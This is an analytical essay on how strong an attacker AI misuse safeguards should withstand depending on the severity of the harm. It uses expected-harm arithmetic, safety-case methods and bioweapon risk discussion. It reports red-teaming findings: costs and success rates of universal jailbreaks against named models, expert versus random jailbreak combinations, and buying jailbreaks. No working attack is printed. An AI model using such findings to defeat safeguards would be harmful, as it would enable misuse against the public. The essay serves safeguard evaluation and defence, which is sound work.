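# How strong an attacker AI safeguards must withstand, by severity of the harm

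## Safeguards, attackers and harms

Companies that build large AI models try to stop people from using them to do harm. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users type and what the models write back, and ban users who keep making such requests. These measures are usually called misuse safeguards. None of them stops everyone, so a developer has to decide which people a safeguard must stop, which may depend on the harm those people could do if they got through.

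Suppose one user asks a model for a text message that will trick pensioners into giving up their bank details, and another asks it for help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The model refuses both, but either user can try again, look online for ways to get past the safeguards, or pay someone who is good at doing so. Some people lose their savings if the first user succeeds, while thousands may die if the second gets useful help. Does the safeguard against scams have to stop attackers as capable as those the safeguard against pathogens has to stop?

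AI safeguards are already stronger against some harms than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests AI models), Xander Davies said that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. His team got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* that the institute attributes such differences mostly to how much effort a company has put into its defences. If that is right, developers largely choose how strong their safeguards are, and it makes sense to ask how strong they should be.

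### Safeguards and the ways past them

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. Some act on a person who is already using the system, some keep people out of it altogether, and some keep the other safeguards working as new attacks appear. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe an imaginary developer that has all of these: it trains its model to refuse, checks customers' identities so that a banned user cannot easily come back, and updates its defences every 24 hours with newly discovered attacks. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

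That developer also runs classifier guards, separate AI models that block dangerous inputs and outputs. One checks each request before it reaches the main model. Another checks the request and the answer together, so it can still block an exchange about a toxin if the question looked innocent but the answer gives instructions.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A prompt that gets a model to tell one insulting joke it would normally refuse to tell is a jailbreak, but it is of little use for anything worse. Making a weapon takes many questions, including questions about steps that go wrong, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will make slow progress. Such an attacker wants a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful questions in a domain. Davies compares it to a recipe that someone can use again and again.

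Researchers disagree about how often a jailbreak must work to count as universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the domains tested. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as it would without restrictions. A jailbreak that succeeds 80% of the time in one of those domains meets only the first definition, so a claim that a model has "no universal jailbreak" means little unless readers know which definition the testers used.

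Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to defeat safeguards in order to test them. In July 2026, for example, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-assembled jailbreaks against four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on average for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither kind of search found one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues note that this does not prove those two models secure, because they left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are often more powerful and more expensive.

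Uplift, the last of the basic terms, is how much more likely or more harmful an attack becomes with the model than with other available tools. A model that writes a scam message provides little uplift, since the scammer can copy an old one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This figure measures uplift because the comparison group could use other available tools. It is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, and a feasible protocol on paper is still a long way from a weapon.

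Clymer and colleagues write uplift as a subtraction:

U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

R(A_post) is the yearly risk when the developer offers the model with safeguards on, and R(A_none) is the yearly risk when it offers no model. Each combines the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. Safeguards lower R(A_post) by wasting attackers' time. Someone who spends weeks on jailbreaks has fewer weeks left for the attack and may give up. If the safeguards waste enough time, using the model saves the attacker no time overall.

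### What makes an attacker strong

Attacker strength is the skill, time, money and access that an attacker brings to getting past safeguards and causing harm. Skill includes both domain expertise, which is knowledge relevant to the harmful task, such as virology or hacking, and jailbreak skill, which is the ability to get past a model's safeguards. A person can easily have one without the other, but people who talk about "expert attackers" often don't say which they mean.

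| | Little jailbreak skill | Much jailbreak skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Little domain expertise** | A casual user. The model refuses, and the user could do little with an answer anyway. | A jailbreaker who knows no virology. Gets answers, but cannot tell whether they are right and may be unable to carry them out. |
| **Much domain expertise** | A virologist who cannot jailbreak. Could judge and use an answer, but does not get one. | A virologist who can jailbreak, or who works with somebody who can. Gets answers, spots the errors and can act on the rest. |

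When red-teamers get a model to comply with a harmful request, they show that someone with their jailbreaking skill can obtain an answer. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The same split appears in the safety case. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as a person with little or no experience in the relevant domain and less than $30,000 to spend. This definition specifies domain expertise and money but not jailbreak skill. To fill the gap, the developer in their safety case hires red-teamers with a record of evading safeguards to stand in for novices, reasoning that if the red-teamers struggle, the average novice will struggle more. This cautious choice is sensible for the top row of the table. It does not cover the virologist, whom Clymer and colleagues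 deliberately exclude by assuming that the model adds significant risk only by helping novices.

Expertise in jailbreaking greatly raised the success rate on two of the models FAR.AI tested. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques (about 6%) worked as universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 combinations (77%) chosen by experts. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The experts drew on the same techniques as the random search, so the gain came from knowing which ones to combine. On the two models where random search found no universal jailbreaks, expert-guided search found none either.

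Time is the component testers report most often, usually as the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. An extra day's work will deter someone who is attacking out of boredom, but probably not someone who has set aside several months for it. Clymer and colleagues therefore estimate how long attackers are willing to spend as well as how long the safeguards delay them.

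Money can replace the other components, since an attacker can buy equipment and may be able to buy a jailbreak that somebody else has found. The developer in the safety case therefore buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price drops below what a novice might conceivably spend.

An attacker may have access to an ordinary account, a version of the model reserved for customers who have verified their identity, or the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Davies describes models with published weights as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Bans don't stop someone who runs the model on their own computer.

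### What makes a harm severe

Severity also has parts, and a harm can be bad on one and mild on another. The most obvious part is how much harm a single incident does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling its most dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is deliberately high, and OpenAI states that it also has safeguards against many harms below it.

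OpenAI itself has a second, lower line. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers risks of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would fall below the first line and well above the second. Both numbers are decisions about where to concentrate attention and don't follow from any theory of harm. The first may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

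The number of incidents also matters. If a million people each lose $1,000 to fraud, the total is $1 billion, the amount in OpenAI's legal definition. But that definition covers only losses from a single incident, and it is unclear whether a fraud campaign is one incident or a million. The definition in the *Preparedness Framework* has no such limit, so in principle many small losses could add up to severe harm. A severity scale based only on the worst single event will leave out harms like these.

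Harms also differ in whether they can be undone. A bank can sometimes refund stolen money, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability most closely is that the harm must be either immediate or beyond any feasible remedy.

The remaining part is whether anyone would notice in time to respond, which may reverse the ranking of the two opening requests. A scam message takes seconds to write, and the first sign of trouble is often a victim's complaint. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon may need months, during which the developer can discover the jailbreak and close it. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all safeguards useless. In their simulation, which used illustrative numbers and what they call a toy model, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, and the developer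 had allowed itself one month for repairs. They concede that a month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast harms as an open problem.

### The graded and the uniform requirement

The UK AI Security Institute advises developers to state what each safeguard is supposed to prevent, and to name the attackers it has in mind. Two rules for choosing those attackers compete:

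- The graded requirement: safeguards must withstand stronger attackers where the harm is worse.
- The uniform requirement: safeguards must withstand the same attackers whatever the harm.

Under the graded requirement, a scam safeguard might only have to stop people who ask directly or paste in a trick from a forum, while a pathogen safeguard would have to withstand someone who works at it for months. Under the uniform requirement, the developer picks one kind of attacker that both safeguards must withstand. This is not necessarily stricter, because if the developer picks casual users, a determined attacker could still get help with a pathogen. If the developer picks determined experts, the scam safeguard has to be as strong as the pathogen safeguard.

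In both rules, a workable reading of "withstand" is that an attacker of the stated strength would probably give up, run out of money or get caught before obtaining enough help to matter. It cannot mean "never fail", because the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. "Stronger" and "worse" are also imprecise. An attacker who has more of every component is clearly stronger, but there is no natural way to rank a rich novice against a penniless virologist, or a reversible harm to millions against an irreversible harm to a few. Anyone who applies the graded requirement has to make such comparisons by judgement.

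A developer could combine the two rules by applying a uniform minimum in every domain and adding requirements that rise with the severity of the harm. Timm and colleagues propose such a minimum, which tests a model against the same collection of widely accessible jailbreaks in five domains, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. They think the full level of protection is hard to define because attackers vary and look for the weakest point.

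Both rules are separate from the question of which capabilities are dangerous. Developers answer that question with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI measures capability on versions of a model that almost never refuse, so that the result does not depend on how good the safeguards are. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company concluded in September 2026 that its model Astra had crossed its highest threshold for hacking. That finding concerned what the model could do with the right tools and access, and stronger safeguards were needed as a result.

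An attacker's expertise in a harmful domain is easy to confuse with their skill at jailbreaking, because the same words are used for both. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point at which a model could give meaningful help to a "novice" with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat. "Novice" here refers to the person's expertise in biology and doesn't specify how good they, or a friend, might be at jailbreaking. A safeguard built only to stop clumsy requests would fail against a biology novice who is good at jailbreaking.

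## The argument that worse harms call for stronger safeguards

The main argument for the graded requirement is that a worse harm can justify the cost of stopping stronger attackers, even though they are rarer than weak ones. A developer should strengthen a safeguard only while doing so averts more expected harm than it costs, and stopping one attacker averts more when the harm is worse. This assumes that other things are equal, which they rarely are, because harms that differ in severity also tend to differ in how many people attempt them and in how much a model helps those people.

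### The premises

Few people dispute that attackers differ in strength. When the UK AI Security Institute tested how far models would assist fraud, it used three attacker profiles: non-technical individuals, technically skilled individuals and organised groups. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted hacking for the research organisation SaferAI. Their paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, grades attackers on a five-point scale, from amateurs to institutions running their top-priority operations.

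It is less certain that strong attackers are fewer than weak ones, but it seems likely, since skill takes years to acquire and most people who have it can earn a living legally. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also treat the weakest of their five tiers of hackers as the high-volume tier in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. But they set each tier's share of the attacks themselves, and they call the result a modelling choice rather than a finding.

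Strong attackers are also harder to stop. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), sophisticated attackers routinely get harmful behaviour out of new models, even though developers train those models to resist simulated attacks. A typical safeguard therefore stops many of the weak attackers and leaves a smaller, more capable group.

A safeguard strict enough to stop that group refuses more requests, including some from people who mean no harm. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, notes that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests,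 alongside figures on how easily people get past them. A classifier guard also has to check every exchange, so the developer pays for computing on many ordinary conversations to catch a few dangerous ones. A developer who wants to ban repeat offenders has to keep track of what users ask and, if the bans are to last, who the users are.

Strict safeguards interfere with legitimate use more in some domains than in others. SecureBio describes the dangerous information in biology as a narrow slice, so a developer can guard it strictly and inconvenience fairly few people. Those few may include virologists with good reasons to ask, which is why GovAI also recommends special access for vetted researchers. Scams are harder to separate from legitimate messages, because a message that tricks a pensioner into handing over bank details looks much like one from the pensioner's real bank. A very strict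 safeguard against scams would therefore interfere with a lot of normal writing.

To set these costs against the benefits, a developer needs a measure of the harm averted. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, which is roughly the yearly average over many years like this one:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that each success does. For each kind of attack, the model's uplift is the difference between the expected yearly harm with AI and without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure uplift as standard practice.

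Now suppose a developer already stops casual users and is wondering whether to stop the next class of attacker as well. It should do so if

N × ΔP × h > C

where N counts the attempts by that class, ΔP is how much the model raises their chance of success once they are past the safeguards, and C is the yearly cost of the extra strength. If N, ΔP and C stay the same, a larger h makes the left side larger, and the developer should stop classes of attacker that it would otherwise have let through. The argument for grading amounts to little more than this inequality, so its conclusion is only as good as the assumption that the other three terms stay put.

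### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented for easy arithmetic. A developer worries about two harms, scams and mass-casualty attacks with a pathogen. Casual, persistent and skilled attackers attempt both. A scammer who gets past the safeguards takes $1,000 from a victim every time. A successful pathogen attack does $10 billion of damage, but most people who get past the safeguards to attempt one still fail.

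| Attacker | Scam attempts a year | Yearly loss from scams | Pathogen attempts a year | Chance of success once past the safeguards | Expected yearly loss from pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 100,000 | $100 million | 10 | 0.00001 | $1 million |
| Persistent | 2,000 | $2 million | 1 | 0.0001 | $1 million |
| Skilled | 100 | $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | $10 million |
| Total | 102,100 | $102.1 million | 11.1 | | $12 million |

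The success chances for pathogens are small because an answer from a model is only part of what an attacker needs. Anterola and colleagues split a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Information helps most at the early stages, while some of the later ones depend on materials and on laboratory skill that people learn by practice. If a novice has one chance in a thousand of getting through the physical stages, then perfect information cannot lift the overall chance above one in a thousand. (They warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are wearing down the physical barriers, so such a ceiling may not last.)

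A safeguard that stops only casual users averts 98% of the loss from scams, and stopping skilled scammers too would save another $100,000 a year. For pathogens, such a safeguard averts about 8% of the expected loss. Skilled attackers who make one attempt every ten years account for 83% of the expected loss from pathogens.

Suppose that stopping skilled attackers costs an extra $3 million a year in either domain. The developer should pay this for pathogens, where it averts $10 million, but not for scams, where it would save victims only $100,000. A uniform requirement would force the developer either to pay for both or to stop only casual users in both, which would leave $11 million of expected loss from pathogens. If the extra cost were only $50,000 a year, stopping skilled scammers would also be worth paying for, and there would be no reason to vary the safeguards by severity.

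Skilled attackers would account for 83% of the loss even if a successful attack did $1,000 of damage rather than $10 billion. Their share is that large because the attack is difficult. A skilled attacker is a hundred times rarer than a casual one but a thousand times more likely to succeed. Severity affects whether the loss is large enough to justify the $3 million. People who argue for grading tend to confuse the effects of difficulty and severity, perhaps because the worst harms are often also the hardest to cause. A severe harm that was easy to cause would call for a safeguard that stopped casual users first, and very reliably.

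The $10 billion figure also depends on an implicit judgement about how much money a death is worth. Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties for biology and in dollars for hacking, partly to avoid arguing over that value.

So far the example has attributed all the harm skilled attackers cause to the model, though they might well have succeeded without it. Suppose that their chance of success is 0.009 without the model and 0.01 with it, so that the model adds only 0.001, while casual and persistent attackers have no chance without it. Skilled attackers then account for $1 million of the harm that the model adds, the same as each of the other two classes, and the total falls from $12 million to $3 million. Stopping skilled attackers is no longer worth the $3 million a year it costs. It is still worth ten times as much for pathogens as for scams, so the ranking of the two harms doesn't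 change, but a developer that measured uplift would build a weaker pathogen safeguard than one that looked only at who succeeds. Deciding how strong a safeguard should be therefore depends heavily on evidence about which attackers gain most from real models.

Anterola and colleagues made a similar calculation for hacking. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. About 73% of the increase comes from the two least skilled tiers of attackers, through phishing, business email fraud and off-the-shelf malware. These figures are illustrations based on the researchers' own assumptions. Even if safeguards or better defences removed the whole contribution of those two tiers, and so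 most of the increase, about $18 billion a year would remain, far above the $1 billion that they use as a reference for catastrophic harm.

### From hours of red-teaming to a yearly risk

In the example, each class of attacker either gets through or is stopped. Real safeguards mostly slow people down, and red-teamers report how long it took them to get through. Knowing that an expert needed 40 hours doesn't establish whether the safeguards are strong enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out that developers currently measure their safeguards without knowing which result would correspond to an acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues address this problem for their imaginary developer with a model that converts red-teaming time into expected harm per year.

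The developer first defines a misuse attempt. In the safety case, an attempt is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. People who ask an alarming question out of curiosity and then lose interest do not count. The developer also sets a limit on the yearly risk it will accept, measured in deaths or money.

Experts on the harm then estimate two things about these novices. One is the time-cost curve, which gives the chance that an attempt has succeeded after a given amount of time. The other is what Clymer and colleagues call the willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how much time novices are prepared to spend before they give up. (They pay in time rather than money.) Someone who would succeed after a year of work poses little risk if almost nobody keeps going for a year. The two estimates combine as

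R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage a successful attempt does, p(t) is the time-cost curve and f(t) is the distribution of the time spent. The integral averages the chance of success over all the novices, from those who give up early to those who persist. This is the same product as N × P × h, except that P now depends on time.

The developer needs this figure for a world without the model, the model without safeguards, and the model with safeguards. Experts supply the time-cost curve for the first case, then adjust it for the second using tests of what the unrestricted model can do. The third case requires a red team.

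The red team works through a set of harmful requests that experts have written to represent the path to the harm. Its members may take the requests in any order and word them however they like. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model would give. When red-teamers are caught, the developer adds time to their score instead of banning them, because a ban would hold up the test. A separate team finds out how long a banned user would need to get back in. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve showing how long they had spent evading safeguards by the time a given number of requests had been fulfilled.

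These results mean little if the red team isn't trying. In the safety case, the contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Members of the public can also take part, but they earn money only for requests they fulfil. No contractor may own shares in the company, since a shareholder would profit if the safeguards appeared to work.

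The last step is to add the delay to the time-cost curve. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice makes the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and simply takes longer. If r requests take r/Q days at a rate of Q a day, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) days, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with the unrestricted model, and p_post is the chance with safeguards on. A novice facing safeguards takes longer to reach the same chance of success as one using the unrestricted model, and by then more of the other novices have given up.

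As another invented example, suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, and each attempt requires answers to 60 requests, at two a day. Novices who get all the answers have a 1% chance of success, and those who stop early have none. Each success causes $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that the red team needed 45 days to get all 60 requests past the safeguards.

| | Days needed | Novices who keep going that long | Expected yearly harm |
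|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 50% | $50 million |
| Model with safeguards | 75 | 10% | $10 million |
| No model | 120 | 4% | $4 million |

The safeguards reduce the expected harm the model adds from $46 million a year to $6 million. If the red team had needed 90 days, the model would have added no expected harm, since a novice would take 120 days with or without it.

If the developer accepts $6 million of added harm, 45 days of delay is enough. If a success did $10 billion of damage instead, the same safeguards would let through $60 million of added harm. To get back to $6 million, the developer would have to delay novices until only 4.6% of them were left, instead of 10%, which would take nearly 90 days. A worse harm does call for a stronger safeguard here, but only in the sense of a longer delay for the same novice. It does not follow from this calculation that the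 developer should start worrying about experts.

The attacker is a novice throughout because experts tested the model's capabilities before red-teaming and judged that only novices gain enough from it to matter. If they judged that it also helped trained virologists, the method would still work, but the developer would need a second set of curves, because a virologist has a better chance of success without the model, probably needs fewer answers from it, and may be willing to spend longer.

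The method also relies on assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. A model with a reputation for being useful to attackers might attract more attempts, and the estimate would then be too low unless the developer had started with a high figure. Another is that the model affects risk only by saving time. If a model gave a novice ideas or confidence they would never have had, however many hours they spent, the time-cost curve would not capture all of the model's effect.

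After release, the developer keeps the red team working for months, with the same access to public jailbreaks that a novice would have. If the estimate is approaching the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access to the model.

### Where the attacker enters an evaluation

The safety case is a worked instance of a more general procedure, which the UK AI Security Institute published in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* together with a template for developers to fill in. It has five steps:

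1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It gathers evidence on whether they work, for instance from red-teaming or automated tests, and either has outsiders collect some of the evidence or has them check it.
4. It plans how to reassess the safeguards regularly, since people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why.

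As a first step, the UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers turn their usage policies into requirements. For example, a policy that forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. Taken literally, this requirement covers every user from a teenager to a foreign intelligence service, and no safeguard could satisfy it. The institute therefore advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind, along with any assumptions behind the requirement.

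Every later step in the procedure depends on that choice of attacker. Testing whether a safeguard stops casual users can take an afternoon with a list of known jailbreaks, but testing whether it stops determined experts requires hiring some and giving them weeks. Evidence that is ample for one requirement can be worthless for the other, so a developer that doesn't specify the attacker can declare almost any result sufficient at step five.

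The institute does not tell developers which attackers to name, or say that safeguards against worse harms must withstand stronger attackers. A developer could follow all five steps while requiring safeguards to withstand the same strength of attacker for every harm. The procedure makes the developer's choice visible, and the expected-harm argument is one way to make that choice.

### Unknown attempt rates

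In the first example, the developer knew that skilled attackers try to cause an epidemic once every ten years, but no real developer knows that rate. When Anterola and colleagues tried to repeat their hacking estimate for biology, they concluded that nobody can observe any of the three terms. The rate of sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero, nobody has seen one succeed from start to finish, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Modellers can use breach reports to correct a mistaken hacking estimate, but they have no such data for biology.

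Asking experts is of limited help. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity specialists estimate the effects of AI on one hacking scenario, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. The specialists differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often each one tries, than over the chance that a step in the attack succeeds. Some of this difference is inevitable, because probabilities cannot exceed one, which limits how far estimates of them can differ. Even though data on hacking exist, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

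A defender of grading can reply that the decision doesn't require an exact number. If the model is responsible for the full 0.01 chance of success, the $3 million safeguard against skilled pathogen attackers pays for itself as long as they try more often than about once every 33 years. If the model adds only 0.001, they have to try more often than about once every three years. The developer only has to judge whether attempts are more frequent than the threshold, and people who could never agree on a rate may agree on that. The comparison with scams is less sensitive to the rate. Even with the smaller uplift, stopping skilled pathogen attackers would be worth less than stopping skilled scammers only if pathogen attempts were rarer than one a century.

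Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving out the attempt rate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes in an issue brief that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds. A developer can test whether a model would significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain a biological weapon, even if it does not know how many such people exist. This is practical, but it is a weaker reply than the break-even calculation, because whoever writes the threshold has already assumed that enough people would try, and readers of the policy cannot tell how many that is.

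I would put more weight on the ranking of harms than on any particular dividing line.

### Repair after the first misuse

In both examples, the safeguard stays the same all year, but real developers repair theirs. Suppose the 100 skilled scams in the first example all use one jailbreak and are spread evenly through the year, and the developer blocks the jailbreak a week after the first scam. About two scams get through instead of 100, and the loss falls from $100,000 to about $2,000. For harms that come in many small instances, fast repair removes much of the need for a stronger safeguard.

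If a single successful attack can cause the whole catastrophe, as with the release of a pathogen, closing the jailbreak afterwards can prevent a second attack but does nothing for the victims of the first. A developer that relied on repair against pathogens because it had worked well against scams would be making a serious mistake. This is an objection to the simple sum, which gives a safeguard the same value whether the harm comes from one event or from thousands. The sum also leaves out a reason to grade safeguards by severity, which is that a safeguard has to be good enough beforehand where the developer cannot learn from the first success.

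The reply is that a developer can repair its safeguards before an attacker causes harm. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer can take a month to respond because novice attackers take so long to prepare. Irreversibility is then less decisive than it looks, as long as preparation is slow and the developer is watching, but neither is guaranteed. An attacker who already has the materials and training may need only a few answers, and the developer may see nothing unusual in them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm.

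The speed of an attack can matter as much as whether anyone can undo the harm. If two harms are equally deadly, the one that takes fewer requests to cause needs the stronger safeguard, even though a severity scale would rank them equally.

### When severity is a poor guide

In the first example, a successful pathogen attack does ten million times as much damage as a successful scam. But stopping casual users is worth a hundred times as much for scams as for pathogens, because casual scammers make 10,000 times as many attempts and each attempt that gets past the safeguards is 100,000 times as likely to succeed. Stopping skilled attackers is worth more for pathogens, but only by a factor of a hundred, or ten if the developer counts only what the model adds.

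A developer also cannot work out uplift from the severity of the harm or the attacker's skill. Murray and colleagues modelled nine hacking scenarios and found that current AI raised the total risk in seven, but it did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. In some scenarios it mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others their chance of success. A severe harm may need only a modest safeguard if the people able to cause it gain nothing from a model. If many people are attempting a mild harm with a model's help, the safeguard may need to be strong.

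Defenders of grading can accept all of this, because their argument included the condition "other things equal" from the start. When other things are not equal, the developer should consider how much harm stopping each class of attacker would avert. GovAI proposes something close to this for biology, where it wants developers to specify how their safeguard requirements tighten as a model's uplift increases, even within one capability tier. Two models could then need different safeguards although the worst harm anyone could do with either was the same. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would rate whether a model's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker.

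The better measure is harder to obtain than severity. A developer can tell without running any tests that an epidemic is worse than a scam. Finding out how much a model helps attackers takes controlled trials with human participants, and the number of people who would attempt an epidemic may never be known. It is therefore reasonable to start with severity, provided the developer revises the result when it learns more about uplift. A developer that ranked the two harms in the example by severity alone would put all its effort into pathogens and overlook the $100 million a year that casual scammers take, which a fairly weak safeguard could save.

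## Which attackers gain from a model's help with weapons

A pathogen safeguard that stops everyone except trained virologists may be adequate if virologists gain little from a model, but it is nearly useless if they gain the most. Biosecurity researchers disagree about who gains, with some worrying most about novices and others about trained scientists working alone or in small groups. States are the strongest attackers, but there is a case for worrying about them least.

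### Novices, scientists and states

Novices are numerous and lack knowledge that a model can supply. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that one person in a million would kill millions of people given the chance. At that rate, the United States would have 300 such people among its 300 million inhabitants, but 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. On those figures, a model would have to add 1,500 times as much to a PhD's chance of success as to a novice's before its help to PhDs created as much risk as its help to novices.

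*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the same forum, also attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced attackers, because many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a testing programme that concentrated on non-experts. The worry about amateurs predates chatbots, and the 2014 article *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* already listed the amateur bioterrorist with access to ever cheaper kits among the field's "myths".

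The post that prompted the comment argues the opposite, that experts benefit from a better model before novices do because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. On this view, a government that waited for novices to succeed would learn of the danger years late. The post is concerned less with world-leading specialists than with people who have some training but are stuck on a particular gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly finds that AI may help experts from neighbouring fields get past gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than new basic competence. In reply to the head count, the post's author points out that some experts have carried out attacks, and that an expert's attempt has higher expected damage. That is reasonable, but the reply gives no figure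 to compare with the 1,500.

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a simple model to compare powerful and weak attackers. They treat an attack as a chain of independent steps, and assume that powerful attackers are much rarer than weak ones but more likely to succeed at each step. In this model, the perpetrator of an attack is still likely to be powerful. But as the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

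Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert has an 80% chance of completing each step of an attack and each of 10,000 novices has a 20% chance. If the attack takes ten steps, the expert can expect about a hundred times as many successes as all the novices together. If it takes four steps, the novices together can expect about forty times as many as the expert. People who fear experts and people who fear novices could therefore both be right, but about different years, because the number of steps can change. Anything that removes steps, such as a ready-made kit or a model that does the design work, shifts the danger towards novices.

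States have the most skill, money and time, so they may need a model least. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* recounts that the Soviet weapons programme developed agents more virulent and harder to treat than those found in nature, long before language models existed. A government that can employ hundreds of specialists gains little from a model that can substitute for one of them. This argument is weaker for a poor state with a small programme, which may be short of specialists.

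This argument is also about uplift, and a state that gains nothing from a model can still be extremely dangerous. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author, complain that AI companies' focus on lone terrorists using viruses leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. Mauroni quotes them with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

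### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having plenty of money and members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. So an untrained person working alone in the 1990s had almost no chance of success, and even a 1,500-fold increase would have left that chance very small.

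It is harder to say whether a model would have rescued the cult's programme. The weapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has studied why Aum and several states got so little from their biological programmes. According to a summary on Eukaryote Writes Blog, she stresses tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down, and secrecy, which forces leaders to trust results they cannot check. A model cannot give someone hands-on experience or make a frightened subordinate honest. It could, however, have answered questions that the cult's scientists did not dare ask an outside specialist, although the company providing it would have been monitoring for such questions. Aum is therefore the kind of attacker for whom a model might have made the difference, but nobody can show that it would have.

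A senior researcher at an American biodefence laboratory probably sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He already had the expertise, so no safeguard on a model would have stopped him.

### Novices at the bench

METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The commentary is by one of the people who later tested whether such a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

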